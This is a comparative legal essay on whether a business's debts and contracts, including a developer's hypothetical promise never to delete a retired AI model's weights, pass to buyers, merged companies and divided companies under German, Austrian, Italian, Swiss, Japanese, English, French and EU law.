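Under the appearance theory, the law protects people who see the same name and assume that the same owner is still running the business. But a buyer that calls itself the seller's successor is also liable, even though the word "successor" shows that the owner has changed. Creditors also do not have to show that the name misled them. The person who sold the Porsche made his contract before ABC took over the dealership, so ABC's use of the name could not have influenced him. If the theory were right, it would cover promises of every kind, since a creditor who thinks nothing has changed expects the business to keep all its promises.

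Under the declaration theory, a buyer that uses the old name tacitly tells the public that it will meet the old debts. This is hard to believe of a buyer like ABC, which had agreed with the seller that it would not. On this theory, the buyer's liability would depend on what people reasonably took it to be promising. They would expect it to pay suppliers, but would be less likely to expect it to keep an unusual promise about old model files unless the promise was well known. They would be more likely to expect it to keep a public pledge like Anthropic's than a clause in a confidential contract, although the pledge would first have to be legally binding.

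The liability fund theory holds that creditors rely on the property of a business for payment, so their claims should follow that property to its new owner. Section 419 of the Civil Code, since repealed, came much closer to this idea. It made anyone who took over another person's entire property liable for that person's debts, and the parties could not exclude this liability. Section 25 fits the theory badly because it depends on a name and does not limit the buyer's liability to the value of what it received.

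The foundation's claim concerns one particular asset, the weights, which only their holder can preserve. If claims should follow the assets that creditors relied on, the foundation has a good reason to argue that its claim should follow the weights. It can argue this even though the fund theory seems to be about money and keeping a promise not to delete a file doesn't require a fund.

In the BGH's view, the new owner is liable because the business has continued, and the old name shows this to the outside world. Karsten Schmidt, a leading commercial law scholar, also relied on continuity but thought the name requirement was unnecessary, because a business can visibly continue without its old name. On his view, Weber could be liable even if it renamed Lindner's business. The courts have not accepted his view, and it is hard to reconcile with the wording of section 25.

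Continuity is the best argument for passing non-monetary duties to the buyer. Customers rely on a business's promises about confidentiality, maintenance or storage as well as on its ability to pay, and the BGH's reasoning does not distinguish between the two.

Another prominent scholar, Claus-Wilhelm Canaris, thought that section 25 had no convincing justification. In his view, it gives the seller's existing creditors a windfall and can make inexperienced buyers liable without their realising it. The second criticism is serious. The Konferenz der Justizministerinnen und Justizminister der Länder's *Bericht der Arbeitsgruppe „Kodifizierung des Unternehmenskaufs“* (2024), a report for Germany's state justice ministers, cites a survey in which about 560,000 of the country's 3.8 million small and medium-sized businesses were looking for a successor by the end of 2026. Some of those owners can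 be expected to sell without specialist lawyers, according to the report. A large AI developer would use such lawyers, so section 25 is least likely to bind the buyers who matter most here.

### Do whole contracts pass?

In the prevailing view, section 25 only makes the buyer an additional debtor, and the contract itself stays with the seller. Reiner and Hermann report that Thiessen, who wrote the section's entry in a major commentary on the HGB, thinks the contract passes to the buyer, with the seller remaining liable for a limited time. This would be a small-scale version of universal succession.

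The difference matters most for contracts that run for years. Suppose the foundation pays Lindner €20,000 a year to store the weights. If the contract passes to Weber, Weber must store them, receives the fee and can use any right to end the contract. If Weber is only an additional debtor, the position is less clear. IHK Arnsberg, a regional chamber of commerce, describes a compromise in which the buyer is always liable for arrears from before the takeover, but is liable for obligations that fall due later only if it is also entitled to what the other side gives in return. Weber would then have to store the weights if it received the fee, but might be able to refuse if the foundation kept paying Lindner.

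That compromise causes a problem for promises made without continuing payment. The foundation may have paid once at the start, or Lindner may have made the promise to settle a dispute. Applied literally, the condition could release Weber because the foundation owed nothing more in return. But the cases on promises to refrain suggest that courts would not apply it so strictly, since a company that has promised a competitor not to repeat an advertisement receives no continuing payment for keeping that promise.

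The justice ministers' report has a chapter on the transfer of contracts in asset sales, with recommendations on transfers without the other party's consent. A reform based on them could make the dispute over section 25 less important, but for now it is safer to plan around the majority's view.

### Arbitration clauses

Berlin's highest civil court, the Kammergericht, held in 2015 and again in 2022 that a buyer who is liable under section 25 is also bound by the arbitration clause in the seller's contract. An arbitration clause requires the parties to take their disputes to a private tribunal instead of a court. It normally binds only those who agreed to it, and German law is cautious about extending it to others because the constitution guarantees access to the proper court. Under these rulings, at least one kind of non-monetary term can pass to the buyer together with a debt.

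The Kammergericht relied on BGH decisions that when a creditor sells a claim, the arbitration clause goes with it. The Kammergericht reasoned that section 25 would not protect creditors properly if they could no longer rely on the clause they had negotiated.

A reasonable objection to this comparison is that someone who buys a claim chooses to do so and can read the contract first, whereas section 25 can impose liability on a buyer that has never heard of the contract. According to the Wolters Kluwer piece, a buyer who keeps the name, organisation and address has chosen to benefit from the existing business relationships. The piece adds that the buyer can often collect money owed to the old business, and that it would be unfair to let it do so while depriving the other side of arbitration.

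These authors acted as counsel in one of the cases, so they are not neutral. Most commentators agree with them, though some have criticised the first decision. The BGH had not ruled on the question when these authors wrote in 2023.

If the Kammergericht is right, the foundation could take Weber to arbitration under a clause that Lindner signed and Weber did not. The rulings also support a broader argument that section 25 entitles the creditor to its whole bargain, including the non-monetary terms. But the cases about promises to refrain are more useful here, because a promise to preserve weights would be a main obligation, while an arbitration clause is attached to another obligation.

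### Promises not to do something

When a German company breaks competition or intellectual property law, a competitor often sends a warning letter before suing. The company can usually end the dispute by promising not to repeat the conduct and to pay a penalty for each repeat. If the promise is serious and meets the legal requirements, it removes the presumption that the company will repeat the conduct, and with it the competitor's reason to seek an injunction. According to a BGH judgment published by Haufe, this can happen even before the competitor accepts the promise.

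These promises can last indefinitely, so the business may well change owners while they are in force. Rödl's *Do company spin-offs and IP injunctions still apply?* (2025) describes a case in which the Berlin Regional Court held that a buyer who takes over a business and continues it under the same name must keep the seller's promise, and must pay the penalty if it does not (decision of 2 April 2012, 52 O 123/11).

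The Berlin court followed a 1996 BGH judgment (NJW 1996, 2866). According to Rödl, the principle is that someone who takes over a commercial business generally takes on the contractual obligations that characterise it, as long as they are relevant to its operations. A regional court's decision does not bind other courts, but this one carries much more weight because it follows the BGH.

The Berlin court required the buyer to produce evidence that it had not known about the promise, and held the buyer to the promise when it produced none. This seems odd, because ignorance is normally no defence under section 25. A likely explanation is that German law usually requires fault before a company has to pay a penalty for breaking a promise not to do something. If so, a buyer that could not have known about the promise would still have to keep it in future, but might not owe a penalty for the first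 breach.

Court orders are harder to pass on. In 2025 the Frankfurt Higher Regional Court refused to enforce an injunction against a company that had received the business in a division. According to Rödl, the contrast depends on whether an obligation is personal to the original debtor or related to the business. The promise in the Berlin case was related to the business because it concerned how the business advertised or sold its products.

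### A promise not to delete

Lindner's promise to the foundation resembles these promises. It requires the company not to do something, has no obvious end date, and would be worth little if a buyer could ignore it. Any company that holds the files can keep the promise by not deleting them, which requires no special skill or personal relationship.

Weber could argue that the promise does not characterise the business, because Lindner might earn nothing from a retired model and never open the files, whereas promises in competition disputes restrict a company's everyday trading. The foundation could reply that making and keeping models is Lindner's whole business, so a promise about what happens to them is relevant to its operations. The wording of section 25 supports the foundation, because it covers debts incurred in running the business and does not require a debt to be typical, but the BGH's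 principle, as Rödl describes it, is narrower.

Another difference is that a competitor who accepts a promise to refrain usually gives up the chance to obtain an injunction, so it would lose real protection if the promise disappeared in a sale. The foundation may have given up nothing comparable. Its position would be stronger if it had given money or data in exchange for the promise. No German court seems to have considered a promise of this kind, but on these authorities the foundation would have the better argument against a buyer who kept the name and registered no exclusion.

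A penalty would make the promise easier to enforce. Under section 348 HGB, a court cannot normally reduce a penalty that a merchant promised in the course of business, even if it is disproportionately high. The BGH did reduce a merchant's penalty on grounds of good faith in a case about children's heat cushions, a decision Rieble (2009) criticised in *"Kinderwärmekissen" und Vertragsstrafendogmatik*. If Lindner had agreed to pay a €500,000 penalty for deleting the weights, the foundation could probably claim that sum from Weber without proving any financial loss.

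Weber might still decide that deleting the files was worth €500,000. If the foundation learned of the plan in time, it could ask a court to forbid the deletion. German courts can punish each breach of such an order with a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of the company's managers.

The promise would be much less useful if the old weights stayed with Lindner when the rest of the business was sold. Weber would be liable under section 25 but could not delete files it did not have. Lindner would also remain liable, but only within the limits of section 26. If it deleted the weights in the sixth year, it could argue that the foundation's claim had arisen too late. A court would probably resist that result, because section 26 exists to free sellers from debts their buyers can pay, and only Lindner could have kept this promise.

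## Do other countries pass a business's debts and contracts to its buyer?

Section 25 of the German Commercial Code makes a buyer who keeps the seller's business name liable for the seller's business debts. In Austria, the seller's contracts and debts pass to the buyer by default, whatever name the buyer uses, so even a promise the sale contract doesn't mention passes to the buyer. Italy and Switzerland have narrower rules, Japan has a rule about names similar to Germany's, and England and France leave most obligations with the seller.

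### Austria: contracts pass by default

Austria used to have the German rule, and Austrian lawyers disagreed about its purpose as much as German lawyers did. Section 38 of a new Enterprise Code (UGB) replaced it in 2007, according to the conference of Germany's state justice ministers (Konferenz der Justizministerinnen und Justizminister der Länder). JUSLINE's *§ 38 UGB Übernahme der Rechtsverhältnisse des Veräußerers durch den Erwerber* gives the current text. Anyone who acquires a business other than by inheritance and continues it takes over the seller's business-related legal relationships, with the rights and debts that have already arisen from them, unless the seller and buyer agree otherwise. The rule excludes highly personal relationships, meaning those so tied to the person who owes the obligation that they cannot pass to a successor.

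Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (2022), explained that a business's contracts pass to its buyer by operation of law, even if the business is small and unregistered, and that claims against the business for wrongs pass too. A patient like ABC, who failed in England to hold the buyer of a hospital liable for abuse by its staff, would probably have had a claim against the buyer in Austria.

However, the buyer must acquire at least the core of a business. The case before the OGH concerned a woman who decorated pharmacy windows and owed an agency €9,484.42 under a settlement. She suspended her own trade and went to work for her partner, who had founded a rival agency with a similar name. The agency she owed sued him, arguing that he had taken over her business. It lost because her business had consisted almost entirely of her own labour. She had no stock or equipment to hand over, and the agency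 suing him had been essentially her only customer. The similar name and her partner's use of her internet domain made no difference.

In Austria, a company that only hired an AI developer's researchers would therefore be unlikely to take over the developer's contracts. Under the employment rules, however, a business transfer can sometimes consist of nothing more than a group of staff.

### A right to object instead of a right to consent

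*Fall 1*, a chapter of an Austrian casebook (Hartlieb and Riss), uses the example of a pub to show why the legislature changed the ordinary rule. Without section 38, the buyer of a pub would need every supplier's agreement to take over its contracts, while the seller might still have to buy beer from the brewery every month for a pub it no longer owned. Section 38 replaces the supplier's right to consent with a right to object, so the contract passes to the buyer if the supplier does nothing.

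The supplier has three months to object after receiving notice of the transfer, and the notice must mention this right. If the supplier objects in time, its contract stays with the seller. Until a contract partner has received notice and the three months have passed, it can deal with either the seller or the buyer. A decision on JUSLINE describes a sale that took effect on 1 January 2013, in which the parties told suppliers and customers by letter that the buyer was taking over the seller's contracts and that they could object within three months. The claimant in that case did not object.

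When a contract does pass, the seller remains liable for existing obligations that fall due within five years of the transfer, under JUSLINE's *§ 39 UGB Begrenzung der Haftung des Veräußerers, Frist*. In one of Hartlieb and Riss's examples, a farmer borrows €100,000, repayable at €1,000 a month from January, and gives his farm away that June. On that schedule, he would not be liable for roughly the last third of the instalments, because they would fall due after the five years had ended. As in Germany, only the buyer would eventually be liable for a promise meant to last for decades.

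### What an Austrian buyer can exclude

The same farmer also has a contract to buy animal feed. He and Tanja, who receives the farm, agree that this contract will not pass to her, but neither tells the feed merchant. The merchant delivers the feed and asks for payment. Hartlieb and Riss conclude that the farmer is still the merchant's contract partner, but the merchant can also claim the price from Tanja.

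Section 38 treats the contract and the liability separately. A private agreement is enough to leave the contract with the seller. For the buyer to avoid liability for debts under it, the parties must also enter an exclusion in the commercial register, publish it in a customary way or tell the creditor. OGH (2024) restates that the register entry must be made at the time of the transfer. Earlier OGH decisions accept a short delay but treat a month as too long, because the entry warns creditors that they may need to act quickly against the seller.

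A buyer can also bind itself by its conduct. In OGH (2003), decided under the old law, a company bought a discotheque and told the heating supplier that it would not take over the seller's contracts. But it asked the supplier to bill it, used the heat and paid for several months. The court held that the company had joined in the debt by this conduct and had to pay the remaining €17,282.72. Similarly, a buyer that kept accepting a foundation's annual fee for storing a model's weights would find it hard to argue that it had never agreed to store them.

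Suppose Lindner, the developer that promised a foundation never to delete the first version of its Amsel model, were a Viennese company and sold its business to Weber. No Austrian court seems to have considered such a promise, but section 38 would probably pass it to Weber. The promise is part of a contract that Lindner made in the course of business, and it is not highly personal, since any company that holds the model's files could keep the promise. The foundation would not need to show that Weber had kept the business's name or known about the contract.

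If Lindner and Weber privately agreed to exclude the contract from the transfer, Weber would still be liable unless they published the exclusion or told the foundation about it. The foundation could then try to make Weber keep the promise, because section 38 does not limit this liability to money. If they published the exclusion, the foundation would be left with a claim against Lindner, which would no longer have the weights.

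### The liability that Austrian buyers cannot exclude

Under section 1409 of the Austrian Civil Code (ABGB), anyone who takes over an estate or a business is liable, alongside the seller, for any of its debts that they knew or should have known about at the handover (JUSLINE, *§ 1409 ABGB*). The seller and buyer cannot exclude this liability to the creditors' disadvantage, even by publishing the exclusion.

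The buyer's liability is limited to the value of what it received. If Weber received a business worth €2 million and had already paid €1.9 million of the business's old debts, it would owe the remaining creditors at most €100,000. Austria's Administrative Court noted that the civil courts expect a buyer to take care to discover debts, for example by inspecting the seller's business records (VwGH 2002). A close relative of the seller who buys the business must prove that they neither knew nor should have known about the debts.

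The OGH (2021) accepted that the rule can apply by analogy when someone buys a single asset that makes up essentially all of the seller's estate. This could matter for a small AI developer whose only valuable asset is a set of weights. The buyer must have known, or had reason to know, of the particular creditor's claim.

But section 1409 would do little to enforce a promise to preserve those weights, because it covers only money debts that already exist at the handover. The OGH (1983) held that a buyer need not perform any specific act, or give up property it acquired in the takeover to someone with only a contractual claim to it. According to a later decision in the OGH case-law summary, the buyer need not continue long-term contracts either. Weber might have to pay a penalty that Lindner already owed the foundation for deleting one model, but section 1409 would not help the foundation if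 Weber deleted another model after the sale.

All these rules apply only if Austrian law does. In a case reported on JUSLINE about a gambling website that had changed operators, an Austrian appeal court thought that the buyer's liability was governed by the law of the place where the transferred business had its seat or where the assets were. It gave permission to appeal to the Supreme Court on this question. On the appeal court's view, a customer of an American developer could not rely on section 38 just because the customer lived in Vienna.

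### Italy: contracts pass, but debts must be in the books

Italian law treats contracts and debts under different articles of the Civil Code. Under article 2558, a buyer takes over the contracts the seller made to run the business, unless the parties agree otherwise or the contracts are personal. The other party to a contract can withdraw within three months of learning about the transfer, but only for a good reason. Withdrawal ends the contract, whereas in Austria, if the other party objects, the contract stays with the seller.

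Article 2559 covers money that customers owe the business. Once the transfer is entered in the companies register, the assignment of those claims is effective even if the customers have not received notice. However, a customer who pays the seller in good faith no longer owes the debt.

Under article 2560, the seller remains liable for the business's debts unless the creditors agree to release it. The buyer of a commercial business is also liable, but only for debts recorded in the compulsory account books. Knowing about an unrecorded debt does not normally make the buyer liable for it. The buyer and seller can agree which of them ultimately bears a recorded debt, but they cannot remove the creditor's claim against the buyer without the creditor's consent.

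In 2019, Italy's Court of Cassation allowed an exception to the account-book rule, which is meant to protect buyers from unexpected debts. It held that judges should consider that purpose and can hold a buyer liable for an unrecorded debt if the parties are misusing the rule to avoid paying a creditor. The obvious concern is a sale in which the buyer and seller are under common control.

Italian courts apply article 2558 only if both sides still have duties to perform. If the foundation pays Lindner €20,000 a year to store the weights, both do, and the whole contract would pass to Weber. If the foundation paid a single sum at the start, only Lindner still has a duty. That duty would count as a debt, so Weber would be liable for it only if it appeared in the account books.

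A promise not to delete a file has no obvious place in account books. The advance payment might appear there, for example as income Lindner had received but not yet earned, but it is unclear whether a court would treat that entry as a record of the promise. The foundation would be safer paying every year than all in advance.

### Switzerland: the buyer announces what it is taking over

Article 181 of the Swiss Code of Obligations applies when someone takes over an estate or a business "with assets and liabilities". A buyer that has chosen to take over the debts becomes liable for them as soon as it informs the creditors or announces the takeover publicly. It does not need the creditors' consent. The assets have to be transferred one by one. Ordinary contracts do not pass as a whole under this article, so the buyer needs the other party's agreement to take over both the rights and the obligations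 under a contract.

The parties can exclude a debt, but they must do so clearly. In one case, the published notice covered the seller's liabilities in general terms. The Federal Supreme Court held that a debt that naturally belonged to the business had passed to the buyer because the parties had not expressly excluded it. The period of joint liability, then two years, had expired, so the creditor could claim only from the buyer.

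The seller now remains liable for three years. If a debt falls due after the announcement, the three years start on the due date. The Konferenz der Justizministerinnen und Justizminister der Länder warned that this can leave the seller liable almost indefinitely under a long-term contract. That would help someone relying on a promise to preserve model weights for decades, because the original developer would not be released after a few years.

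Most AI developers would use the Merger Act of 2003 rather than article 181, whose fourth paragraph refers registered companies, foundations and sole traders to that Act. Under that statute, a business can pass as a whole by one legal act, but the transfer contract must include an inventory. Walder Wyss' *Auslegung eines Vermögensübertragungsvertrags nach Fusionsgesetz* describes a 2017 transfer in which the inventory for a company's property division was a balance sheet. A promise missing from the inventory would normally stay with the seller, so Swiss law protects forgotten promises much less than Austrian law does.

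### Japan: liability for keeping the trade name

Under article 22 of Japan's Companies Act, a company that acquires another company's business and keeps using the seller's trade name becomes liable, along with the seller, for the debts that arose from that business. This includes unrecorded debts and debts the buyer did not know about. The buyer can avoid liability by registering an exclusion without delay after the transfer. It can also avoid liability to a particular creditor if both it and the seller promptly notify that creditor. In Germany, notice from either of them is enough.

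After two years, the seller is released from its obligations to any creditor who has not made a claim or given advance notice of one. Someone holding a promise to preserve weights would therefore need to give the seller notice soon after the sale, even if nobody had threatened to delete the weights.

A small change to the business's name is more likely to protect a buyer from old debts in Japan than in Germany. In 1963 Japan's Supreme Court held that a buyer trading as Shin Yoneyasu Shoten, or "New Yoneyasu Shoten", had not continued the old name, Yoneyasu Shoten, because people in business understand "new" as a sign that the buyer is not taking over old debts. In Germany a buyer is liable even if it adds "successor to" to the old name.

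But the same court has also extended the rule beyond company names. In a 2004 case, a golf club's new operator had kept the club's name but not the previous operator's company name, and a member wanted his deposit back. The court applied the trade-name rule by analogy, because members would naturally think that the same operator was still in charge or that the new one had taken over the old one's debts. The new operator could have avoided this result by promptly refusing to let existing members use the course.

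This gives creditors of an AI developer an argument they probably lack under German law. If Weber bought Lindner's business and kept offering Amsel to the same subscribers, the foundation could compare the model's name to the golf club's. Weber could reply that a club's name identifies the organisation people have joined, while "Amsel" identifies only a product.

A buyer that does not keep the seller's name can still be liable under two other articles. Article 23 applies if the buyer advertises that it is taking over the seller's debts. Article 23-2 applies if the seller transfers the business knowing that this will harm creditors whose debts stay with the seller. If the buyer also knew, those creditors can claim from it up to the value of what it received.

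### England: nothing passes without agreement

In 1937 an English court approved the transfer of a colliery company's entire business to Doncaster Amalgamated Collieries, under a statute that allowed the court to transfer "property" and "liabilities". Mr Nokes, a miner, later stayed away from work, and the new company took him to court for breaking his contract. In *Nokes v Doncaster Amalgamated Collieries* (1940), the House of Lords held that he had no contract with the new company. Lord Atkin thought the right to choose one's employer was the main difference between a servant and a serf.

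TUPE has since reversed the result in *Nokes* for most employees. For other contracts, the principle in that case remains the starting point, so a seller needs the other party's agreement to pass on its duties. No general rule makes a buyer liable just because it continued the business, kept the name or knew about the debts.

A buyer who knows about a promise still runs some risk. English law makes it a wrong to procure a breach of someone else's contract. Suppose Baker Ltd knew that Hart Ltd had promised to keep a customer's wedding negatives for thirty years, bought Hart's archive to clear it out, and threw the negatives away. The customer might have a claim against Baker for its own wrong. She would have to prove that Baker actually knew of the promise and intended the breach, which is much harder than relying on a rule like Austria's.

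### France: a short list of contracts

French law does not treat a business as a separate estate with its own debts, so a buyer does not take on the seller's debts. Statutes pass some contracts to the buyer, mainly employment contracts, insurance on the business's property and, for a publisher, its contracts with authors. The seller can also assign the lease of its premises to the buyer, even if the lease prohibits assignment. Any other contract transfers only if the other party agrees.

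Creditors get a claim on the sale price instead. The buyer must publish the sale, and the seller's creditors then have ten days to object to payment of the price, even if their debts are not yet due. This prevents a seller from disappearing with the money. But an objection must state the amount owed, so objecting is more useful to a supplier with an unpaid invoice than to a foundation that wants someone to keep a file.

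### Germany considers the Austrian approach

In a February 2024 report, the Konferenz der Justizministerinnen und Justizminister der Länder recommended that Germany move towards the Austrian rule. A business may have so many contracts that a buyer cannot realistically collect every consent. A contract partner that knows the sale depends on its consent can also use this to renegotiate. In practice, sellers and buyers often act between themselves as if a contract had passed to the buyer, while the seller formally remains bound by it. But a seller leaving the business seldom wants to stay involved in its contracts.

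The report points out that German law already makes exceptions to the consent rule, for example for tenants and insured property. Copyright licences are another exception, because a business can transfer them to its buyer without the author's consent. The author can revoke a licence if the buyer's use would be unreasonable, and the buyer becomes jointly liable for the seller's obligations to the author unless the author expressly agreed to the transfer. A legislature that wanted promises about AI models to bind whoever buys the weights could use this rule as a precedent, because it binds the buyer of an asset to promises connected with it.

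The report's proposal would pass business-related contracts, claims and debts to a buyer who continues the business. The transfer would include contracts the parties had forgotten but could exclude highly personal obligations. The seller and buyer could agree on exceptions, though they would probably have to publish them. The other party to a contract might receive a right to object, as in Austria, or to end the contract in exceptional circumstances.

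In June 2024 the ministers asked the federal justice minister to appoint experts to draft legislation (Justizministerkonferenz, *TOP I.15 Kodifizierung des Unternehmenskaufs*, 2024). Germany's bar association opposed the whole project (Deutscher Anwaltverein, *Vorschläge der Landesjustizministerkonferenz zur Kodifizierung des Rechts des Unternehmenskaufs*, 2025). It argued that people should be free to choose their contract partners, and that a period for objections would leave everyone unsure who was bound. It also thought parties could already solve the problem by agreeing to a transfer in advance.

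The last argument is reasonable for a lease or a supply contract that lawyers negotiate carefully, but not for forgotten promises, which an automatic rule would do most to preserve. The association was still opposed on 30 June 2026, according to the Lobbyregister's *DAV lehnt Vorschläge der Landesjustizministerkonferenz zur Kodifizierung des Rechts des Unternehmenskaufs ab* (2025), and no draft law seems to have followed by early December.

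### Competition law: liability follows the enterprise

EU competition law can hold a successor liable without any of these conditions. Between 1994 and 2002, several Finnish companies ran an asphalt cartel. Other companies bought all the shares in some of them, dissolved them and carried on their businesses. When the city of Vantaa sued over the excessive prices it had paid, the buyers argued that under Finnish law only the companies in the cartel were liable, and the ones they had bought no longer existed.

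In *Skanska* (C-724/17, 2019), the Court of Justice held that the new owners had to compensate the city. EU competition rules apply to an "undertaking", which means an economic unit, whatever its legal form. The owners were liable for the old infringement because they had continued the same economic activity, a principle lawyers call economic continuity. The Court reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid paying damages by restructuring.

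*Skanska* does not set a general rule for asset sales. The companies that had broken the law no longer existed, whereas the seller in an asset sale usually still exists and normally remains responsible for its own infringements. The Court was also protecting the effectiveness of the ban on cartels, and no comparable public policy supports a private promise to keep a model's weights. The principle might make the buyer of an AI developer liable for the developer's part in a cartel, but it would not transfer the developer's contracts.

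### The rules compared

| Rule | When it applies | What reaches the buyer | Must it be recorded or known? | How the parties can opt out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria, section 38 UGB | Buyer continues the business | Contracts, debts and other business relationships | No | Agreement leaves contracts behind; excluding liability also needs registration, publication or notice |
| Austria, section 1409 ABGB | Buyer takes over an estate or business | Liability for money debts, up to the value received | Buyer knew or should have known | Only with the creditor's consent |
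| Italy, article 2558 | Buyer acquires the business | Contracts that both sides must still perform, unless personal | No | Agreement between seller and buyer |
| Italy, article 2560 | Buyer acquires a commercial business | Liability for earlier debts | In the compulsory account books | Only with the creditor's consent |
| Switzerland, article 181 | Buyer takes over the business with its debts and announces it | The debts taken over | No, but the announcement matters | Clear exclusion of the debt |
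| Japan, article 22 | Buyer keeps the trade name | Liability for the business's debts | No | Prompt registration, or prompt notice from both parties |
| England | No general rule outside employment | Only what the buyer and the other party agree | Not applicable | Not needed |
| France | Sale of a business | Contracts listed in statutes | No | Depends on the contract |
| EU competition law | Buyer continues the business of an infringer that no longer exists | Liability for the infringement | No | Not possible |

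## What passes when companies merge or divide?

In Austria, a business's contracts pass to its buyer unless the seller and buyer agree to leave some behind. The parties to a merger have no such choice. Everything the disappearing company owns and owes goes to the company that absorbs it, including promises that both managements have forgotten. In a division, part of a company can pass in the same way, but a written plan sets out which obligations go where. A legally binding promise to preserve an AI model should therefore survive a merger, but what happens to it in a division depends largely on the plan.

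### From heirs to companies

Under Roman law, an heir who accepted an inheritance had to pay the dead person's debts even if they exceeded the value of the estate. In 531 the emperor Justinian allowed heirs to limit their liability to what they had inherited if they drew up an inventory. Modern civil law offers similar protections. A German heir normally has six weeks to refuse the inheritance, and one who accepts can still take steps to limit liability to the estate.

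German lawyers used to think of a merger as a kind of inheritance. Rieble (1997), in *Verschmelzung und Spaltung von Unternehmen und ihre Folgen für Schuldverhältnisse mit Dritten*, recounts that they compared the end of the absorbed company to a death. The law does not recognise rights without an owner, so the company's estate had to pass to someone.

Rieble thought this comparison stopped working when Germany introduced divisions in 1994. A company that transfers one department goes on existing, and the companies involved choose what to transfer. Even in a merger, in his view, the old company ends because its estate has passed, rather than the reverse. If so, necessity cannot justify imposing a new debtor on the creditors. Rieble justified it by the freedom businesses need to reorganise, but he did not think that freedom excused every interference with other people's contracts.

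### How a merger takes effect

*Directive (EU) 2017/1132* requires member states to have rules for mergers. In a merger by acquisition, one or more companies transfer all their assets and liabilities to another company and cease to exist without going into liquidation. Their shareholders receive shares in the acquiring company, and sometimes a limited amount of cash. The EU rules on domestic mergers cover public limited companies. Schweitzer's *Company Transformations, Corporate Divisions, Mergers* (2012) explains that Germany and several other countries apply similar rules to private companies.

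Suppose Lindner, the Munich developer that promised a foundation never to delete the first version of its Amsel model, merges into Weber. The two managements draw up a merger agreement, a notary notarizes it, and the shareholders of both companies approve it. Lindner's whole estate passes to Weber only when the commercial register for Weber's seat records the merger. At that moment, under section 20 of the German Transformation Act (UmwG), Lindner also ceases to exist and its shareholders become shareholders of Weber. Once the merger is registered, a defect in it does not reverse these effects.

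Weber now has the weights and is bound by the promise to the foundation. The merger agreement does not need to mention either, and a clause excluding the promise would not affect the foundation.

The foundation cannot stop the merger, even if it distrusts Weber. Only shareholders can delay registration by challenging the merger in court. Rieble explains that a creditor with a veto could force the old company into liquidation or act as a "predatory" creditor and sell its consent.

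### What creditors get instead of a veto

Under section 22 UmwG, a creditor whose claim is not yet due can ask for security, such as a bank guarantee. The creditor must notify the company in writing of the basis and amount of the claim within six months of the merger's announcement, and must show that the merger endangers fulfilment of the claim. Members of the absorbed company's management and supervisory boards can be liable for damage caused by carelessness in the merger. Schweitzer notes that some countries, including the UK, have gone further than Germany in protecting creditors.

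These protections suit a lender better than the foundation. A promise to keep a file is difficult to value in money, and a bank guarantee would provide money but would not preserve the file. Rieble made a similar criticism of the whole Act, which protects creditors against ending up with a poorer debtor but has almost no rules about what happens to the content of their contracts.

One exception is section 21, which deals with contracts that conflict after a merger. Suppose Weber had promised a publisher that it would delete every model in its possession trained on the publisher's books, and Amsel was trained on those books. Each company could keep its promise before the merger, but Weber could not keep both afterwards. If neither side had fully performed either contract, a court might use section 21 to adjust Weber's obligations fairly, although the section was written for supply and purchase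 contracts. The foundation could then lose some or all of its protection, even though the promise made to it had passed to Weber intact.

### A fine for a company that no longer existed

On 15 February 2011, Portuguese labour inspectors checked the working-time records of a retailer called Good and Cheap and found that some staff had worked too long without a break or had too little rest between shifts. A week later, the company and a larger retailer, Modelo Continente, registered draft merger terms. The merger took effect on 31 March. The inspectors sent Good and Cheap their reports on 4 April, after it had ceased to exist. In September 2012 they fined Modelo Continente for the offences.

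A merger passes on all of a company's liabilities. In *Modelo Continente Hipermercados SA v Autoridade para as Condições de Trabalho* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that these include the obligation to pay a fine imposed after the merger for offences committed before it. The Court rejected Modelo Continente's argument that it could not inherit a fine that nobody had imposed before the merger. If the liability did not pass, it would disappear with the old company, and a company that expected a fine could avoid it by merging.

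The Court also held that the EU merger rules protect both existing creditors and anyone who becomes a creditor after the merger because of something that happened before it. This could help a person who discovers years later that the absorbed company had broken a contract.

Modelo Continente objected that its own shareholders and creditors could not have known what the merger would cost them. The Court replied that an acquiring company can investigate the other company beforehand and ask for warranties, and that its creditors can seek safeguards. Investigating is more useful than asking for a warranty, because a warranty from a company that is about to disappear has little value. The warranty would have to come from the shareholders or someone else who will still exist after the merger.

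A binding promise that nobody listed should pass in a merger, since a fine can pass before anyone has imposed it. The judgment concerned money owed to a state, but the rule it applied covers all liabilities. Showing that its lawyers had never seen the foundation's contract would therefore not help Weber. It would have a much stronger case if it could show that Lindner had only published a statement of intent, because a merger does not turn a statement into an obligation.

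The European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar result in a French case. Inspectors found breaches of the Commercial Code at Carrefour hypermarchés France. Its sole shareholder, Carrefour France, then absorbed it and was fined for those breaches. Carrefour France complained that a penalty should fall only on the offender. According to ECHRCaseLaw's *Carrefour France v. France* (2019), the court observed that the absorbed company had ceased to exist legally but that its activities had continued. Penalties are among the most personal of a company's liabilities, so the case makes it harder to argue that an ordinary promise is too personal to survive a merger. However, the case involved a parent absorbing its own subsidiary.

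### Three ways to divide a company

German law has three kinds of division. McDermott Will & Emery's *Implementation of the Reorganization Directive ("UmRUG")* gives their English names:

- In a split-up, a company transfers its whole estate to at least two others and ceases to exist.
- In a spin-off, it transfers part of its estate and survives, and its shareholders receive shares in the company that takes that part.
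- In a hive-down, it also transfers part of its estate and survives, but it receives the new shares itself.

The companies that take the assets can be existing or new. *Einheit 14* (Fest, 2026) notes that a single division can use both. All three kinds of division use partial universal succession, in which a defined part of an estate passes as a whole.

The division plan defines that part. German law calls it a plan when the recipient is a new company and an agreement when the recipient already exists. The plan must describe the assets and liabilities precisely enough to show where each one goes, although it can refer to inventories and balance sheets instead of describing each item. Under section 131 UmwG, the assets and liabilities pass according to the plan when the commercial register for the dividing company's seat records the division. As in a merger, creditors do not have to agree.

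Rieble notes that the companies in a division can allocate rights and obligations largely as they like. A division plan could give Amsel's weights to one company and the promise to preserve them to another. This cannot happen in a merger, because the weights and the promise both pass to the same company.

If the plan for a split-up does not allocate an asset, and a court cannot work out from the plan where it should go, the asset goes to all the recipients under section 131(3), in proportion to the net assets each receives. For example, if one recipient gets net assets of €6 million and another gets €4 million, they share the unallocated asset 60 to 40. If they cannot share the asset itself, they divide its value. Retired weights are an unusual case because both companies could keep a full copy. In a spin-off or hive-down, an unallocated asset normally stays with the original company.

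The EU rule is stricter for liabilities. If a company divides its whole estate and the plan does not allocate a liability, the recipients are jointly and severally liable for it, so the creditor can claim the full amount from any of them. Member states can limit each recipient's liability to the net assets it received. The rule began in a 1982 directive and is now in Article 137(3) of Directive 2017/1132, according to *EU judgments relating to company law* (2025).

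### Pollution that nobody had measured

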